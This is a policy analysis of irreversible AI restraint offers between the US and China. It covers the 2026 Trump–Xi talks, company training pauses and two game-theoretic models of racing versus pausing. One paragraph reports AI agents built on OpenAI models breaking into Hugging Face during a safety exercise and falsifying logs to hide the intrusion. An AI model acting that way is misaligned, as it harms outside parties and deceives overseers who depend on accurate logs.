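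Escrow, automatic punishment and enforced chip rules mostly move the risk rather than remove it. With escrow, both sides depend on a custodian, who might give in to pressure from either side. With automatic punishment, they depend on a trigger that could miss a real attack or respond to a false one. With enforced chip rules, they depend on the inspectors and on the states that approve each update. Moving the risk can still be worthwhile, since a neutral custodian may be more reliable than a hostile rival. But the leader has to estimate how often the custodian would fail, and no state has experience with such an arrangement for AI.

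A leader making an offer in late 2026 would have few of these tools. It could propose matched limits on large data centres that both sides can already find, with frequent checks, a withdrawal clause and a ban on a few systems aimed at the rival's nuclear forces. This would leave the rival exposed to small hidden projects, so the leader would probably have to keep the first steps modest enough that neither side could lose much to such projects.

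## Why are irreversible offers so rare in AI?

A proposal like this would go well beyond what the United States and China publicly agreed when President Trump met Xi Jinping twice in the autumn of 2026. The two governments promised to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work that year. None of these steps required anyone to give up a capability permanently.

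Bolder offers may exist that outsiders cannot see, because the public record covers only what governments and companies were willing to announce. A leader might make an irreversible offer in private to avoid an argument at home, and a rival that refused might not want to publicise the offer.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

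Such a channel could still prevent an unintended war. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. But the channel doesn't limit either country's AI, and either side could stop using it at any time.

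Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations.

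VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It was also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

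The military agreement is a promise about how to use AI, which is the hardest kind for a rival to believe. It would also do little to protect China even if the United States kept it, because an American president could personally approve a first strike that AI had planned and made possible, and a human would have been involved throughout.

On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for Trump, who had been adamant that regulation would help China. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, so the United States was discussing shared limits with China while trying to keep it behind.

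### What the companies paused

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They also tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

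Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies kept their models, chips and staff, so they could restart quickly. They were also trying to make their own systems safer, not to reassure a foreign government. A Chinese official could conclude that an American company would stop after an accident, but not that it would give up its lead.

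In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that the evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Outside evaluators could make a later promise easier to check, but they would not prevent either company from building a more powerful model.

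Anthropic once went further and pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was public, but no outside body enforced it, so Anthropic could end it by rewriting its own policy. A government that relied on such a pledge would be trusting the company's future managers to see the competition as its present ones do.

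### Why would a leader hold back from an irreversible offer?

Keeping the option to decide later is one of several reasons a leader might refuse to make an irreversible promise. The easiest way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what a leader would do if each were its main reason.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The leader wants a way back | It accepts limits that it can reverse and refuses permanent ones |
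| The leader doubts that there is a threat | It becomes more willing to hold back after an accident or a scare |
| The leader wants the advantage | It refuses even temporary, well-monitored limits while it is ahead |
| The rival has not asked | It makes an offer once the rival demands one or threatens to act |
| Nobody can verify destruction | Talks break down over inspections, and the leader offers whatever is easiest to check |
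| Domestic politics forbids it | The government tries to make an offer, and voters or the legislature stop it |
| Companies own the capability | The government offers its own military systems and leaves the companies alone |

In September Trump rejected brakes of any kind, so the wish to keep a way back cannot be the main reason for the American position. If he had objected only to permanence, he could have offered a six-month pause.

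The companies' behaviour fits the option-value explanation better. They paused when they could easily restart, and Anthropic now reserves the right to continue when a competitor is close behind. But a company also loses customers during a pause, so it has a reason to keep pauses short even if it doesn't value being able to decide later.

Trump's own words suggest that the advantage of being ahead discourages irreversible offers. He told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" and later said he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. He also directly linked being ahead to his refusal to open up.

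Bessent's argument is more defensive. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls American AI companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may sincerely want that lead as a hedge, but an official who wanted dominance would also have good reason to describe it as defence.

A leader's choices would be better evidence than its speeches of whether it wants protection or advantage. One that wanted only protection would lose little by giving up a submarine-tracking system, while one that wanted the advantage would keep it. If China began to catch up, a leader that wanted the advantage might become more interested in mutual limits because it would have less advantage to lose, whereas one that wanted protection would be more reluctant to part with its reserve.

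There is some evidence that leaders hold back more when they can see a danger. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked another company. Trump announced the joint guardrails amid growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He said the technology "may be too super", though he had also called it "almost completely good". A few events close together are not enough to show that one caused another.

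The fear that AI will malfunction is different from the fear that a rival will attack. Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which sounds more like concern about accidents. An American president who expected China to tolerate a growing American lead would see no need to give something up to reassure it, even if he was very worried about AI itself.

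China may also have asked for something other than American restraint. Its most visible complaint in November was about chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American restrictions. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, it may prefer better chips to an agreement that would freeze both countries where they are. It might also expect that if it asked the United States for restraint, it would be asked for the same in return. This explanation is hard to test, because China could have asked for American restraint privately.

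Verification is an obstacle, but the two governments do not seem to have got far enough for it to stop them. They have not published a way to check even their agreement on human control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lack of political will matters more than a lack of technical means. They expect a superintelligence project to need data centres large enough for satellites to see, and to be separate enough from the civilian economy for inspectors to recognise. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make such a project harder to detect. Their confidence seems premature, given how many chips a determined state might already be able to hide.

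American voters are not an obvious obstacle to restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, but Trump continued to promote them. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence.

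But someone who wants safer AI may object to giving up a lead for China's benefit. An American Enterprise Institute commentator, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. A president who made an irreversible offer would have to answer that charge without being able to promise to resume later.

Private ownership explains less of the rarity of irreversible offers than one might expect. The American government already restricts where companies may sell advanced chips, and Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Enforcing that rule would also prevent American chips from being kept in escrow abroad. A government that can impose such limits to help it compete could presumably also impose limits as a form of restraint.

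The government also controls its own armed forces, and it has been expanding their use of AI. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop more AI and drone capabilities. If ownership were the main obstacle, we would expect the United States to be more willing to offer restraint on the systems it owns.

The desire to stay ahead therefore explains the American government's public position better than the desire for a way back. But the two reasons reinforce each other. A government that stopped seeking dominance would still have to worry about cheating, breakout by others and its own mistakes, so it might offer only temporary limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

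### What if the leader bound itself first?

Two theoretical papers help show when a leader might gain by holding back before its rival does. Katzke and Futerman argue for mutual restraint from the same assumptions that others use to argue for racing, which are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that even if a state avoided war and kept control of its AI, the few people running the AI might become too powerful for democracy to survive.

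In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

The threshold is low only because the winner gains so little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. The argument for mutual restraint requires believing both that the winner gains a decisive advantage and that winning would be very dangerous. Trump seems to accept only the first.

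If the rival valued winning alone at 2, a leader could safely give up the race first, because the rival would then get 10 by holding back too. But if the rival valued winning alone at 12, it would race, and the leader would end up with nothing. The leader would therefore have to know how the rival saw the danger before taking an irreversible step.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that commitment devices can solve this problem, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. Their objection is strong against public pledges and deposits. It applies less directly to foreclosure, which doesn't rely on a penalty, though foreclosure still leaves the leader's survival dependent on the rival.

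They prefer a promise, backed by verification, to hold back for as long as the rival does. Each side would then know that the other could detect cheating and would start racing too. This is an argument for reversible restraint, because a leader that had destroyed its ability to resume could still detect cheating but could not respond by racing.

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a leader and a rival, that each choose between racing and pausing. They assume that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. The most important quantity is C, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of winning safely.

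Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, W the share of the benefits that only the winner receives, and s the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. Let B measure how much a state gains by racing while the other pauses. The rival will join the leader's pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × P − 1

The leader will pause even if the rival races if

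C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (eᴮ − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. In one case that Roussel and colleagues consider, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5. Their formulas then give these thresholds.

| Leader's chance of winning | C at which the rival joins a pause | C at which the leader pauses even if the rival races |
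|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

A leader that is far ahead can pause more easily, but its rival has less reason to follow. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is 2, it should pause whatever the rival does. But the rival will race, because cutting corners gives it a real chance to overtake. The leader's chance of winning then falls to 67%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

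Binding itself first would help the leader most in a close race that frightened both sides. If each state had a 50% chance of winning and C were 4, neither would want to pause while the other raced, but each would pause if it were sure the other would. A believable pause by either state would therefore stop the race. If C were only 1, the other state would race anyway, and the paused state's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 18%.

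The rival is easier to persuade if the loser also shares in the benefits of AI. With an even chance of winning and W reduced to 0.7, it would join a pause once C reached about 0.8, half the original threshold. Greater uncertainty about who would win has a similar effect. A leader that wants the rival to match its restraint could therefore start by promising to share the benefits, provided the rival believes the promise.

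These results support a pause, but not always an irreversible one, because in the model a state that pauses can still win, which accounts for much of the appeal of pausing. With a 90% chance of winning and C at 2, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 to the leader and a mutual race about 0.47. If the leader gave up the capability for good, it would get nothing even if the rival then developed superintelligence safely, because the winner takes everything. The leader would prefer giving up the capability to racing only if C were above 5.1.

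Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. It has only two states, which each choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the race ends as soon as one succeeds. The 15% risk is loosely based on surveys of researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The paper appeared without peer review. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

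Their claim that self-interest may soon favour a moratorium depends on how governments see the danger. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the international AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and the safety institutes that governments founded around then as evidence that concern is rising. But unless they already had a large lead, the people who decide whether to pause would have to believe that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. Trump has moved from refusing to slow AI down at all to talking about guardrails, but he considers AI "almost completely good", so he is unlikely to believe that.
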